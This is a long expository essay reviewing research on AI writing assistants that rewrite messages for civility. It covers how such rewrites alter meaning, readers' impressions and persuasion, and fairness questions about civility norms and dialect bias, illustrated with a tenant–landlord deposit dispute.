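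Some tools leave the rewriting to the commenter. *AI-Mediated Communication for Civil Online Discussion* describes two experiments on comments about divisive issues such as "No Kids Zones", the South Korean cafés and restaurants that refuse children. In the first, 423 people drafted a comment and could revise it before posting. Each person saw a score for how positive or negative their wording was, a suggestion to rewrite, both, or neither. People who saw a score were about 62% more likely to revise than those who got a generic suggestion. Those with the most negative drafts were the most likely to revise, and their tone improved. The second, larger experiment added AI-written rewordings.

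The reported results are about revision and tone, not opinions, so they can't show whether readers or writers changed their minds. The score also gives writers a reason to change their content. "This rule humiliates parents" is a negative sentence because it makes a serious criticism, and an easy way to raise its score is to criticise less.

An assistant could also influence who talks to whom. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, studied this with 711 Americans in 80 online sessions. Participants discussed a controversial topic in groups of three or four for three minutes, then could stay, join another group or start a new one. They did this four times. In some sessions, GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, suggested messages to participants as they talked.

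One version of the assistant was given only the user's stance and told to reinforce it "even if it is divisive". The other was also given the stances of the rest of the group and told to acknowledge their points, look for common ground and sound cooperative. The researchers then measured how strongly people sorted themselves into groups with similar opinions, on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher numbers mean more sorting.

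With the cooperative assistant, the sorting score fell by an average of 0.135 over the session, a significantly different change from that in sessions without AI. With the other version of the assistant, sorting did not differ significantly from the sessions without AI, though the groups' average opinions drifted further apart. In another experiment, people saw a standing instruction to be cooperative but got no suggested messages. Their tone became a little more positive, but they sorted themselves much as people did without help.

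Across all conditions, only 6.4% of participants changed their stated stance at any point. The true share may be higher, because updating a stance was optional and participants whose views shifted slightly might not have bothered. The combined figure also doesn't show whether one version of the assistant changed more minds than another.

This assistant also did more than adjust tone. It wrote new messages from a participant's survey answers, without needing a draft. One cooperative suggestion was about protecting children while also welcoming migrants who "can enrich our community", which is an argument for immigration as well as a friendly way to discuss it. Of the suggestions participants used, they sent 96% unchanged.

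Huq and colleagues' result suggests that tone could also affect conclusions more slowly. Someone who stays in a mixed group will hear more opposing arguments than someone who leaves, and might eventually find one convincing. Twelve minutes of discussion is too short to test this.

### Help with tone and help with reasoning

AI can shift political opinions in short online experiments when its task is to persuade, which makes these null results more informative. Argyle (2025) tested four kinds of persuasive AI. All four changed attitudes significantly compared with a control group and shifted support towards candidates who shared the views the AI had promoted, but their effects on democratic reciprocity were weaker and inconsistent. By contrast, the GPT-3 assistant in the earlier gun-law study increased reciprocity with no detected change in attitudes, so respecting opponents and agreeing with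 them seem to be at least partly separate.

Arguing against an AI can also soften people's opinions. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), people who defended their own side while an AI argued the other softened their stance and came to see their opponents more favourably, though some of that goodwill wore off between sessions. The comparisons between AI and non-AI groups had limited statistical power, so it is unclear how much of the softening depended on the opponent being an AI.

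The closest thing to a direct comparison between help with tone and help with reasoning comes from *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper on two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants. The main tool was an AI that held a Socratic dialogue, prompting people to set out the arguments for their own position. The first experiment dealt with gun restrictions related to mental health, and compared this with three alternatives:

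- an AI that helped people regulate their emotions
- an AI that corrected their grammar
- reflective writing

People with extreme positions moderated their views significantly more after the Socratic dialogue than after the alternatives. The second experiment compared the dialogue with grammar correction alone, on abortion, handgun regulation and voter ID checks. People with extreme positions again became more moderate, most of all on abortion. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. Only some of these effects remained after a month.

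An analysis of the transcripts suggested that the dialogue worked by leading people to consider other perspectives, not by improving their arguments. Its effect was concentrated among people who started with little confidence in their views, readily followed cues from political leaders, or seldom talked to supporters of the other party.

The emotional-regulation AI is the closest of these tools to a tone assistant, but it worked on how people felt rather than on the wording of messages to an opponent. The comparison shows only that it moderated opinions less than the Socratic dialogue did, so it may still have had a small effect.

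The experiments suggest that in brief political discussions between strangers, AI help with tone can make people feel better understood and more respectful of opponents. Any effect on their policy opinions has been too small for these studies to detect. AI that argues a case or questions people about their reasons can noticeably change those opinions. None of the experiments tested a dispute in which two people had to reach an agreement.

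The Socratic dialogue also shows that an assistant can influence people while saying little. It asked people for their own arguments, and their positions still moved. These participants reported the same sense of agency as those who only had their grammar corrected, so asking users whether they felt free to make up their own minds would not have revealed which assistant had changed their positions.

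## How much does an AI rewrite change what a person seems to say?

The gun-law study compared people's opinions before and after a chat, so it can't show whether each person correctly understood what the other thought. A rewrite can mislead a reader about the sender's views without changing anyone's opinion. If it makes the tenant sound more certain or more willing to compromise than they are, the landlord will respond to a position the tenant doesn't hold.

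*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) measured such false impressions. In the summer of 2025, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political propositions, such as that the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons as bullet points and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then used just one of these three to write another paragraph for them, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion.

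A separate group of 10,017 readers, who did not know AI was involved, rated the paragraphs and their writers on 29 dimensions. The researchers compared the ratings for each writer's own paragraph with those for the AI version, including any edits. They left out the 16% of cases in which the writer preferred their own paragraph.

The two versions differed significantly on all 29 dimensions. These are some of the differences:

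| Readers' impression | Average change with AI (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| How informative the text was | +23.4 |
| The writer's optimism | +9.6 |
| How clear the text was | +9.5 |
| The writer's confidence | +7.8 |
| How extreme the writer's opinion was | +4.5 |
| The writer's friendliness | +4.5 |
| The writer's openness to changing their mind | −0.8 |
| The writer's anger | −3.7 |

With AI, people came across as friendlier and calmer, but also as more confident and more extreme. The biggest change was in how informative the text seemed. A paragraph usually becomes more informative by gaining facts or reasons, so the AI had probably added content as well as improving the wording.

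A rewriting assistant starts from a complete message, so the most relevant cases are those in which the AI had the writer's full paragraph. The distortion was roughly half as large in those cases. Across the 20 impressions that readers rated on 100-point scales, the average difference between versions was 10.5 points when the AI had only a rating and 10.2 when it had bullet points, compared with 6.0 when it had to "improve" a full paragraph and 4.8 when it had to "rewrite" one. The figure of 4.5 for extremity combines all of these cases, and the effect on extremity was largest with bullet points, so it was probably smaller than 4.5 for rewritten drafts.

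Röttger and colleagues also asked the writers to describe themselves on the same questions, and the AI versions gave readers a less accurate picture of them. Even so, more than half of the writers who preferred the AI version said they did so partly because it expressed their views better than they could.

The AI also changed some people's writing much more than others'. Writers at the 10th percentile for how confident their own words seemed gained 18.3 points of apparent confidence, while those at the 90th percentile gained 2.6. Some of that gap may be due to chance, because a paragraph can score low partly because of who happened to rate it, and a second version would then tend to score closer to the average anyway. But if much of the gap is real, a hesitant tenant and an articulate landlord could use the same assistant and the tenant would benefit more.

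### Why writers accepted the changes

Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were small. In 63% of cases, they preferred it to the paragraph they had already written, so they weren't choosing it to save work.

Yet most of the writers disliked some of what the AI did. On average, they rated the acceptability of AI making their political views seem more extreme at 35 out of 100, compared with 81 for making their writing clearer. They may not have known that AI could make them seem more extreme. To find out, the researchers repeated the experiment with 669 new writers and showed some of them a warning, for example that "AI tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme". These writers had to acknowledge the warning before editing and again before choosing a version.

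The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the text or preferred the AI's version. Each group had 154 to 185 writers, so the study could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but the warnings clearly didn't get most people to edit carefully. Lack of awareness may not have been the main problem. Readers who found a writer confident and clear also tended to find them extreme, so a writer who wants to sound confident and clear may also seem extreme. When the researchers selected AI drafts that stayed closer to the writer's stance, people liked the results less.

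The warnings also described only a general tendency of AI, so writers had to work out whether it had affected their own paragraph. A specific note, such as "This version no longer accuses your landlord of theft," would give the tenant a definite change to accept or reject. The experiment doesn't show whether people would ignore that kind of note too.

### Effects on trust and persuasion

A false impression matters more if readers act on it. Röttger and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether readers do, using paragraphs the AI had written from bullet points. They picked 200 pairs in which the AI's paragraph and the writer's own had made very similar impressions, and 200 in which the impressions differed most.

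In the first experiment, 802 readers played a game that economists use to measure trust. For each paragraph, readers had 20p and could pass any part of it to the author, who would supposedly receive triple what they passed on and decide how much to give back. Readers passed on 1.56p more when AI had helped with the paragraph. The difference was 0.58p where the AI had distorted impressions little and 2.49p where it had distorted them a lot.

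In the second, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it. On a 100-point scale, the AI versions moved them 1.41 points further towards the writer's side than the human versions did. The advantage was 2.87 points for the high-distortion pairs. For the low-distortion pairs it was not significant (p = 0.88), and the other two figures imply that it was close to zero.

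This suggests that a rewrite may not make a message more persuasive if it leaves the reader's impression of the sender intact, which is encouraging for anyone who wants an assistant to affect only the process. But the researchers sorted existing pairs by the amount of distortion rather than assigning it randomly, and the AI had changed weak paragraphs the most. The high-distortion group therefore probably contained more badly written originals, which almost any competent rewrite would beat.

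The measure of distortion averaged all 20 scales, including clarity and informativeness. The extra persuasion could have come from better reasons rather than a friendlier or more confident tone. The AI worked only from bullet points, so these two experiments provide little evidence about what happens when it lightly rewords a finished message.

### Why another study found more neutral essays

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) report seemingly contrary results in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*. They asked 100 Americans to write an essay on "Does money lead to happiness?" and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. Of those 55, 28 used it little or not at all to generate text, and 27 relied on it heavily. GPT-4o then classified each essay as answering yes, answering no or staying neutral.

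The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people who wrote without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. Heavy users also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

The study randomly assigned who could use the AI, but participants chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness might be more likely both to write a neutral essay and to let an AI write it. So the result doesn't establish that the AI made anyone's essay neutral, although it may well have.

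Differences between the two studies help reconcile their findings. Röttger and colleagues' models always had a position to start from, because they were given the writer's rating, reasons or draft. In the other study, people writing about money could ask the AI an open question without telling it what they thought. Such questions tend to get noncommittal answers. In one published transcript, a participant asked how money leads to happiness, and GPT-4o-mini began by calling the relationship "complex and multifaceted". That question also invites an answer of "it depends" more than a proposition about compulsory vaccination does.

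The measures differ too. GPT-4o could rate an essay neutral for insisting that money brings happiness only up to a certain income, while a human reader might find its author extremely sure of that view. And Röttger and colleagues compared two paragraphs by the same person, whereas Abdulhai and colleagues compared essays by different people.

For the tenant, the most important difference is probably whether the AI starts from their own draft. An assistant revising a draft that states the tenant's demand may make them sound more insistent. If it receives only "write to my landlord about the deposit", it may produce a balanced message with no clear demand.

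### What happened when models corrected essays

Abdulhai and colleagues also studied a task much closer to rewriting. They took 86 essays that students wrote about self-driving cars in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An expert had commented on each first draft, and the student had revised it. The researchers gave the same first drafts to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from expanding the essay to correcting its grammar.

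To measure changes in meaning, the researchers converted each version of an essay into numbers, as Argyle and colleagues had done with the gun-law messages, and calculated the distance between versions. The students' own revisions had moved their essays short distances in various directions. The models' revisions moved them further, and mostly in the same direction.

The essays shifted even when the models were told to revise only for grammar. But in the main comparison the models also received the expert's comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. These instructions conflict, since a model can't address a comment about weak evidence by correcting grammar. Without the comments, grammar correction shifted the essays only about a third as much (0.013 compared with 0.042 for GPT-5-mini). The researchers also describe large changes from "minimal" edits, but the prompt for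 these told the models to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length, which does little to limit the changes.

The distances can't show which claims changed, so the published examples are more informative on that point. One student argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons", so "perhaps" America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and dropped the "perhaps". It kept the conclusion that America isn't ready, but the new reason supports the opposite conclusion. The change would be easy to miss when skimming, since the new sentence is fluent and discusses the same things.

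When asked for a general revision, the models also cut the number of pronouns by 40–60%. This would matter more in a dispute than in an essay about cars, which can do without many of its pronouns. When a tenant writes "You left us without heating", "you" identifies the person the tenant holds responsible.

### Rewording replies to sound more receptive

None of these writers was answering an opponent. Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan (2024) ran the closest test of what a rewriting assistant would do in an argument. In *Promoting Constructive Deliberation*, they tried to make hostile online replies sound more receptive while preserving their meaning. They took about 2,000 pairs of comments and disagreeing replies from American political forums on Reddit, each at most 30 words long, and excluded the most abusive replies. GPT-4 then rewrote every reply using each of six strategies, guided by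 a definition of the strategy and five examples.

They also used an automatic classifier to check whether each rewrite contradicted the original reply:

| Strategy | Typical words that GPT-4 added | Rewrites flagged as contradictions |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | "it might be" | 1.3% |
| Elaboration (asking about or restating the other view) | "it sounds like" | 1.6% |
| Grounding (pointing to common ground) | "I also think" | 1.9% |
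| Acknowledgement | "I understand your" | 2.4% |
| Agreement | "I agree that" | 2.5% |
| Gratitude | "thank you for" | 2.8% |

A plain paraphrase produced contradictions 1.0% of the time, and a simple request to be "more receptive" produced them 5.0% of the time. Detailed instructions on how to be receptive seem to have been safer than the simple request.

Crowd-workers compared rewrites of 75 replies with the originals on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers meant the rewrite was more receptive. Rewrites using the six strategies averaged 1.6 and scored significantly higher than both the paraphrase and the simple request. The most abusive replies improved more than the mildest ones.

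The low contradiction rates are weaker evidence that the meaning survived, because a rewrite can omit an accusation without contradicting the original. For example, "You stole my deposit" could become "I feel frustrated about the deposit" and pass the check, since both can be true. The check wasn't designed to catch additions either, as Kambhatla and colleagues point out.

Rewriting a message to emphasize common ground carries a particular risk of adding claims the writer didn't make. Suppose the landlord writes, "You wrecked the kitchen", and the tenant answers, "You knew the boiler was broken." A rewrite might begin, "I agree that the kitchen needed repairs, but you knew the boiler was broken." This keeps the tenant's claim about the boiler and contradicts nothing in the original, but it also concedes a point about the kitchen that may be worth several hundred pounds.

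The researchers also measured similarity of meaning, using the same general technique as Abdulhai and colleagues. Their six strategies scored higher than the paraphrase only when they compared the rewrite with the original reply and the opponent's comment together. A rewrite that repeats some of the opponent's words will do well on that comparison. When they used the original reply alone, the paraphrase and the simple request for receptiveness scored higher than the six strategies.

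Neither measure captures a loss of force well. The researchers define hedging as adding words that "soften the force of a statement", so a successful hedge must make the claim less forcefully. In one of the examples they wrote for GPT-4, the original reply calls single-issue voting "an absolutely ridiculous position to hold", and the hedged version says it is "perhaps" not the best position. Both express disapproval, but someone who read only the hedged version would think the writer had a mild reservation.

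When the researchers asked GPT-4 for agreement alone, it tended to side with the opponent, even where this contradicted the original reply. Changing the wording to "compromise and agreement" helped. That is a reasonable fix for a forum argument, but in a dispute about money, offering to compromise changes the substance.

Some published rewrites reverse the writer's position. In one reply, the writer tells a white commenter that their whole family is "automatically privileged". The elaboration rewrite instead attributes that opinion to the commenter and then adds, "I don't agree with that." GPT-4 seems to have mixed up the two people's positions, as GPT-3 did in one of the gun-law chats.

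Kambhatla and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off between making a message sound receptive and preserving its meaning. The most receptive rewrite may preserve less of the original than a subtler one. They did not ask their crowd-workers whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, so the size of the trade-off is unknown.

### When the criticism goes with the insult

Removing an insult can also remove an accusation. In another of Kambhatla and colleagues' examples, two people are arguing about children in handcuffs. One writes that the other would have been fine with it if the children had been black, addresses the other as "you racist" and adds that the child was not harmed. In GPT-4's version, the same person begins with "I share your horror" and calls the handcuffing unacceptable "regardless of race".

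The rewrite removes the insult and the allegation that the other person cares about children of only one race. It even expresses sympathy with the person the writer was attacking. The automatic check flagged this example, but a rewrite that only deleted the charge of racism might have passed.

Researchers call removing abuse from a text "detoxification". In *AraDetox*, El-Haj (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite 10,500 abusive Arabic social media posts, each in four varieties of Arabic. El-Haj instructed the models to remove insults, slurs and threats but keep the meaning, target and stance. Three native speakers judged 2,400 of the rewrites and found that 86–93% preserved the meaning and 12–25% introduced new content, depending on the model and the variety of Arabic.

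These figures probably overstate how well the models preserved meaning, because El-Haj had already made them redo outputs that substantially changed it. An automatic similarity score also can't guarantee that a rewrite keeps the original meaning. Every rewrite in the collection exceeded the study's threshold for similarity of meaning, including those that the native speakers judged to have lost the meaning.

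Even a rewrite that El-Haj presents as successful arguably turns name-calling into an allegation about conduct. The original post reads "No, you are the dog, you pig", and in the new version the poster tells the other person that they are behaving unacceptably. El-Haj sees this as keeping the criticism and dropping the abuse, but the original doesn't mention anything the other person did. If the landlord in the deposit dispute received a message like this, they might reasonably ask what behaviour it referred to.

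El-Haj warns that detoxification can weaken a speaker's stance, sanitise legitimate political expression and remove evidence of abuse. The instruction to remove threats would need particular care in a dispute, because it could remove threats of legal action as well as threats of violence. A tenant is entitled to threaten legal action, and the landlord needs to know about it. If an assistant softens a landlord's menacing messages before the tenant sees them, the tenant may not realise that they are in danger, and may have nothing to show a court.

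### How far the results apply to disputes

Opinion essays mostly contain views and reasons, while the tenant's message contains a duration, an accusation and a claim to money. A rewritten essay can make its author seem five points more extreme even if it keeps every argument. Cutting "three weeks" from the tenant's message might hardly affect how extreme the tenant seems, but it could weaken their case. The ratings and distances in these studies weren't designed to detect such omissions.

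The instructions also differ. Röttger and colleagues asked for text to be improved or rewritten, not made calmer. Their readers saw less anger in the results, but Abdulhai and colleagues found that general revisions increased the use of both positive and negative words. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) studied several models improving argumentative texts and found that English texts became more negative. An assistant told to calm a dispute would presumably tone the language down, so the finding that AI makes people seem more extreme may not hold for it. It could easily make them seem less committed than they are.

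Rewriting also changes a message's length, which could make the problem worse. Huber and Niklaus found that the models generally shortened long essays but made very short arguments about 40% longer, apparently by adding detail. In *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026), people used AI to rewrite their replies to hateful posts, and the results were about two-thirds longer than their drafts and denser in information. Messages in a dispute are often a few sentences long, so an assistant may be more likely to add something the sender never said.

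On the other hand, people might check a rewrite more carefully when their own money or relationship is at stake. *ASIDE* (2026) hints at this. Pairs of people went back over a real conflict between them, with an AI suggesting what had been going on at each point. Participants accepted 65% of the 142 suggestions they reviewed, changed 30% and rejected 6%. One complained that "the tone came out heavier than what we actually said". Participants made more corrections than Röttger and colleagues saw, but they were reviewing an interpretation of a past argument and had to decide whether each suggestion was right. Someone in the middle of a quarrel, with a polite message ready to send, may check less carefully. People in the gun-law chats almost never edited the rewordings they accepted.

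The readers in Röttger and colleagues' study also knew nothing about a writer beyond one paragraph. The landlord has met the tenant, has probably received messages from them before and knows something about the boiler. This should make it harder for a rewrite to create a false impression of the tenant's character. This background is less help in judging what the tenant intends to do next, such as whether they will really go to court, because the landlord has to judge that largely from the message.

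The readers who trusted AI-assisted writers more did not know about the AI, but the landlord may know or guess that one helped. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes experiments with messages of blame and apology, some of them labelled as written with AI help. People treated the labelled messages as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character. Disclosure could therefore reduce the unearned trust that a rewrite attracts, but it might also make the landlord discount the tenant's sincere apology for the kitchen.

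## Does a civil tone itself persuade, and does asking for one favour a side?

Most of the AI rewrites in these studies changed what the sender said as well as how they said it. But suppose the tenant types "You knew the boiler was broken, you clown", and the assistant suggests dropping only the last two words, which leaves every claim intact. If the landlord is then more likely to pay, the assistant has helped one side without changing the substance of the message. Whether that happens depends on whether civility makes a message more persuasive.

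### How researchers measure a receptive tone

The most developed research on this concerns conversational receptiveness. In *Conversational receptiveness*, Yeomans, Minson and colleagues (2020) developed an algorithm that scores a text's receptiveness using words and phrases that readers experience as engagement. Writers wouldn't always choose the same ones. According to slides from Harvard Kennedy School, people who try to sound more receptive tend to fall back on politeness and formality.

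A follow-up paper, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, lists the weights in an updated version of the algorithm:

| Typical wording | Weight in the score |
|---|---|
| "I understand", "I agree", "you are right" | about +0.26 |
| "Maybe", "sometimes", "I think" | +0.04 to +0.05 |
| "Great", "I love" | +0.03 |
| "Because", "therefore" | −0.004 |
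| "I don't agree" | −0.02 |
| "Just", "only", "simply" | −0.05 |
| "Did not", "would not", "never" | −0.07 |

Acknowledging and agreeing raise a writer's receptiveness score far more than anything else, so writers can raise their score by conceding points of substance, for example by saying "you are right". Negations lower the score, but complaints are hard to make without them. The complaint "You did not fix the boiler and you never answered my emails" depends on its two negations, yet an assistant trying to maximise the score would have a reason to remove them. Experiments that teach people to write receptively therefore don't hold the content fixed, and some of their effects may come from concessions.

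### What receptive writers gained

In one of the 2020 studies, senior managers, mostly from US state and local government, chatted online with a colleague who disagreed with them about the death penalty, public sector unions or police brutality. The analysis covered 119 pairs, who each exchanged five rounds of messages. Managers rated more receptive partners as better teammates, advisers and representatives of their organisation. The managers' ratings of their own receptiveness didn't predict how their partners saw them.

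Yeomans and colleagues also found that Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors who disagreed with them. Both results are correlations. Someone who writes "I see your point" may simply disagree less, and so give the other person less to attack.

To test for cause and effect, the researchers taught some writers a "receptiveness recipe" based on the algorithm. Readers found these writers more desirable as future collaborators and rated their messages as more persuasive, though readers can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. In a popular summary reposted in Braver Angels' *The Right Way to Talk across Divides*, one of the researchers makes the stronger claim that the trained writers shifted readers' beliefs more.

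The follow-up paper tested whether a receptive tone spreads to the other side. Researchers trained 354 of 729 writers in receptiveness and asked all of them to respond to a political opponent's statement. More than 2,300 people who shared the opponent's politics then replied to the writers. Training raised the writers' receptiveness by 1.44 standard deviations, a very large effect, and that of the replies by 0.31. On a common scale, the replies changed about a seventh as much as the writers' own messages. So an assistant that helps only the tenant would probably make the landlord a little more receptive too, but would change the tenant's tone much more.

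### Did a warmer tone change minds?

The evidence that receptiveness changes opinions is weaker. In *Beyond persuasion*, Minson, Hagmann and Luo (2023) asked supporters of COVID-19 vaccines to write or talk to people who were hesitant about them. Those trained in receptiveness came across as more reasonable and trustworthy, but were only as persuasive as people told to persuade as hard as they could. This could mean either that receptiveness doesn't make people less persuasive or that it doesn't make them more so. Receptiveness had a clearer effect on people's willingness to talk at all, which rose by 50% when participants had learned the technique and knew that the other person had too.

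The field experiment *Listen for a change?* tested the common belief that listening to people makes them easier to persuade. According to Hebrew University's *Does Listening Really Change Minds?*, listening improved the connection between the two people but didn't seem to make persuasion more effective. What people said, especially their personal stories, may have mattered more than how they said it.

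Experiments in which an AI argues against conspiracy theories also suggest that building rapport adds little to persuasion. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of such a dialogue with GPT-4 on 1,297 people, and the dialogue still reduced belief under most of the changes the researchers made. David Rand, who studies these dialogues, told Nieman Lab that in a follow-up the AI worked just as well when told to skip the rapport-building and present the facts. He guessed that it would do worse if it were "outright rude".

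### What rudeness costs

That guess matters here, because an assistant that deletes "you clown" removes rudeness rather than adding warmth. Vargiu, Nai and Valli (2024), in *Uncivil yet persuasive?*, kept a political argument the same and changed only the two sentences that introduced it. One version called the opposing view "insane" and another expressed respect for people who held it. The researchers expected the rude version to persuade less, but overall it did not, across 1,340 participants in Switzerland and 1,820 in the United States. People with darker personality traits responded better to rudeness, as did those with populist attitudes in the American sample. A Japanese experiment on comments by ordinary citizens, *Effect of Online Political Incivility on Message Persuasiveness*, also found no evidence that uncivil comments persuade less.

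The experiment by Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues tested fairly directly whether a civil tone persuades, because it varied tone separately from evidence and willingness to compromise. A respectful tone raised the share of high-quality replies by nine percentage points, compared with six for giving evidence and five for signalling compromise. None of the three detectably changed people's positions or how certain they were. About 3,230 people answered those questions. If half of them saw each tone, the study had roughly an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, so any effect of tone on these opinions was probably small.

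The same participants thought that disrespectful writers made weaker arguments and knew less about politics. Popan, Coursey and colleagues (2019), in *Testing the effects of incivility during internet political discussion*, found a large effect of this kind when they varied civility and argument strength independently. PsyPost's *Study highlights how incivility can backfire in online political discussions* reports that even strong arguments seemed less logical to the 356 participants when the people making them were uncivil.

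These findings are compatible, since readers with firm political opinions can think less of an argument and still keep those opinions. The loss of credibility could matter more to an adjudicator who has no opinion about the deposit and must decide whom to believe.

Rudeness can also hurt the side that uses it. In *The Impact of Comment Slant and Comment Tone on Digital Health Communication*, people read comments below a post promoting face masks. Comments in favour of masks made readers more willing to comply than comments against them did, but incivility reduced this benefit.

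*The Dr. House Effect* (Garcia‐Marques, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception. In three experiments with 78 to 96 participants each, students received skincare advice from either a dermatologist or a teenager's mother. The dermatologist was more persuasive when impolite, by 0.41 to 0.52 standard deviations. Politeness made the mother more persuasive in the first two experiments but made no significant difference in the third. The samples were small, and the smallest of the three effects for the dermatologist is significant only on a one-sided test. The impolite version also differed in content, since it told listeners that they might not get any prettier. If the pattern held in disputes, softening a heating engineer's blunt report on the boiler could weaken it, while softening the tenant's message would make it more persuasive.

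Rudeness most consistently makes people less willing to listen. In *Negative Impact of Online Political Incivility on Willingness to See Political Comments* (2024), Japanese participants were less willing to see further comments from someone who had been uncivil about the Kishida cabinet, then in government. The cabinet's opponents also became less willing to see comments from anyone who disagreed with them. *Incivility Diminishes Interest in What Politicians Have to Say* describes a similar loss of interest in uncivil politicians, even among their own party's supporters.

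Civility seems to get people to listen more reliably than it persuades them. In a dispute over money, being listened to may be much of what one side lacks. Even a tenant with a good case gets nothing if the landlord deletes their message unread.

### Equal treatment, unequal help

If a civil tone makes people more willing to listen, an assistant that only the landlord can use gives the landlord an advantage. Giving it to both sides doesn't guarantee that they benefit equally.

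In a hypothetical dispute, each message has a rudeness score from 0 to 10. The recipient has a 90% chance of reading a message properly and answering its main point if it scores 0, and each point of rudeness lowers that chance by 5 percentage points. The assistant halves the rudeness of every message and keeps every claim.

| | Rudeness before | Chance of an answer | Rudeness after | Chance of an answer | Gain |
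|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | 8 | 50% | 4 | 70% | 20 points |
| Landlord | 2 | 80% | 1 | 85% | 5 points |

The assistant has followed the same rule for both, but the tenant gains four times as much. Real rewrites may well have similarly uneven effects. Kambhatla and colleagues found a larger improvement for abusive replies, which suggests this, although the raters were outsiders rather than the opponents.

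Whether this is unfair depends on the starting point. Before they used the assistant, the landlord was 30 points more likely to get an answer for reasons unrelated to the merits, and the assistant halved that gap. Someone who thinks disputes should be decided on their merits will welcome the change. The landlord may reply that they took the trouble to write politely and the tenant didn't. The gap would grow to 35 points if only the landlord had the assistant and shrink to 10 if only the tenant had it.

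More of a hearing doesn't always mean more money. Suppose the deposit is £1,000, and a landlord who ignores the message pays nothing. A landlord who answers makes an offer that depends on how likely the tenant seems to sue: £600 after a furious message and £400 after a calm one. The tenant's average receipts are then:

- furious message: 0.5 × £600 = £300
- calm message: 0.7 × £400 = £280
- calm message that convincingly states the anger and the intention to sue: 0.7 × £600 = £420

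The calm message gets more answers but slightly less money, because the landlord no longer sees how determined the tenant is. With different numbers, it could easily get more money. So an assistant's designers can't tell which side a rule about tone will favour just by checking that it applies to everyone.

### Who decides what counts as civil?

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), the political theorist Lynn Sanders argued that asking citizens to deliberate calmly and reasonably favours people who already speak that way and whom others already take seriously. Sanders cited research on American juries, in which men and people of higher status tended to talk more and have more influence. A discussion can therefore look respectful even when some participants have little chance of being heard. Sanders proposed giving more room to testimony, in which people describe their own experience without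 having to use terms that everyone shares.

Iris Marion Young made a related argument in *Inclusion and Democracy* (2000). People can take part in a discussion and still have what they say dismissed because of how they say it, which Young called internal exclusion. In her view, where norms prize dispassionate, orderly speech, people take calmness as a sign of objectivity and emotion as a sign of weak reasoning. Popan and colleagues' participants made a similar inference when they found uncivil speakers less rational. But Young didn't oppose courtesy, and thought that greeting people and acknowledging them publicly made discussion more inclusive.

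In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be counterproductive and still be apt, meaning that it is a fitting response to a real wrong. She is objecting to what people often tell victims of injustice, that anger will only hurt their cause. Someone whose apt anger would hurt their cause has to choose between responding fittingly to the wrong and protecting their own interests. Srinivasan calls having to make this choice an "affective injustice" on top of the original wrong.

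In the deposit dispute, the landlord has the money and had heating during the three weeks, so staying calm is easy. The tenant has more to be angry about. An assistant that prompts both of them to be civil therefore demands more self-control from the tenant, who is the person wronged if the tenant is right about the boiler.

An assistant must also apply somebody's idea of civility. *Incivility Does Not Exist* argues that perceptions of incivility depend on the context and on who is judging, so it isn't a fixed property of a message. Vargiu and colleagues describe "civility policing", in which a political establishment invokes civility to discredit minority views. They suggest this can leave people feeling more marginalised and more inclined to see incivility as a good thing.

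### Dialect and toxicity scores

Automatic measures of tone have misjudged some groups more than others. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues found that people labelling tweets to train hate-speech detectors were more likely to apply labels such as "offensive" to tweets with features of African American English. Models trained on these data learned the pattern and were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in that dialect or by self-identified African Americans. People were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in.

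Later research suggests that vocabulary explains part of the problem. Camille Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias Toward African American English (AAE) in Hate Speech Classification*, found that removing profanity reduced the share of AAE tweets that classifiers flagged by roughly 20–30%, leaving most of the flags in place. This doesn't show whether the profanity was hostile, since friends also swear at each other.

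Large language models can have a less visible form of this bias. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models texts in African American English and standard American English without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and were more likely to suggest convicting them of crimes. Training on human feedback had reduced the models' openly racist statements but not their prejudice against speakers of the dialect. The researchers didn't test judgements of civility, and the models they used are now old, so the results can't show how a current assistant would treat an angry message in dialect.

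Measures of receptiveness could have a similar weakness, although none of these studies tested for it. Several English dialects, including African American English, use more than one negative word for a single negation, as in "You never fixed nothing". A score that deducts points for each negative word could penalise such a sentence for its grammar.

### How much of the objection survives?

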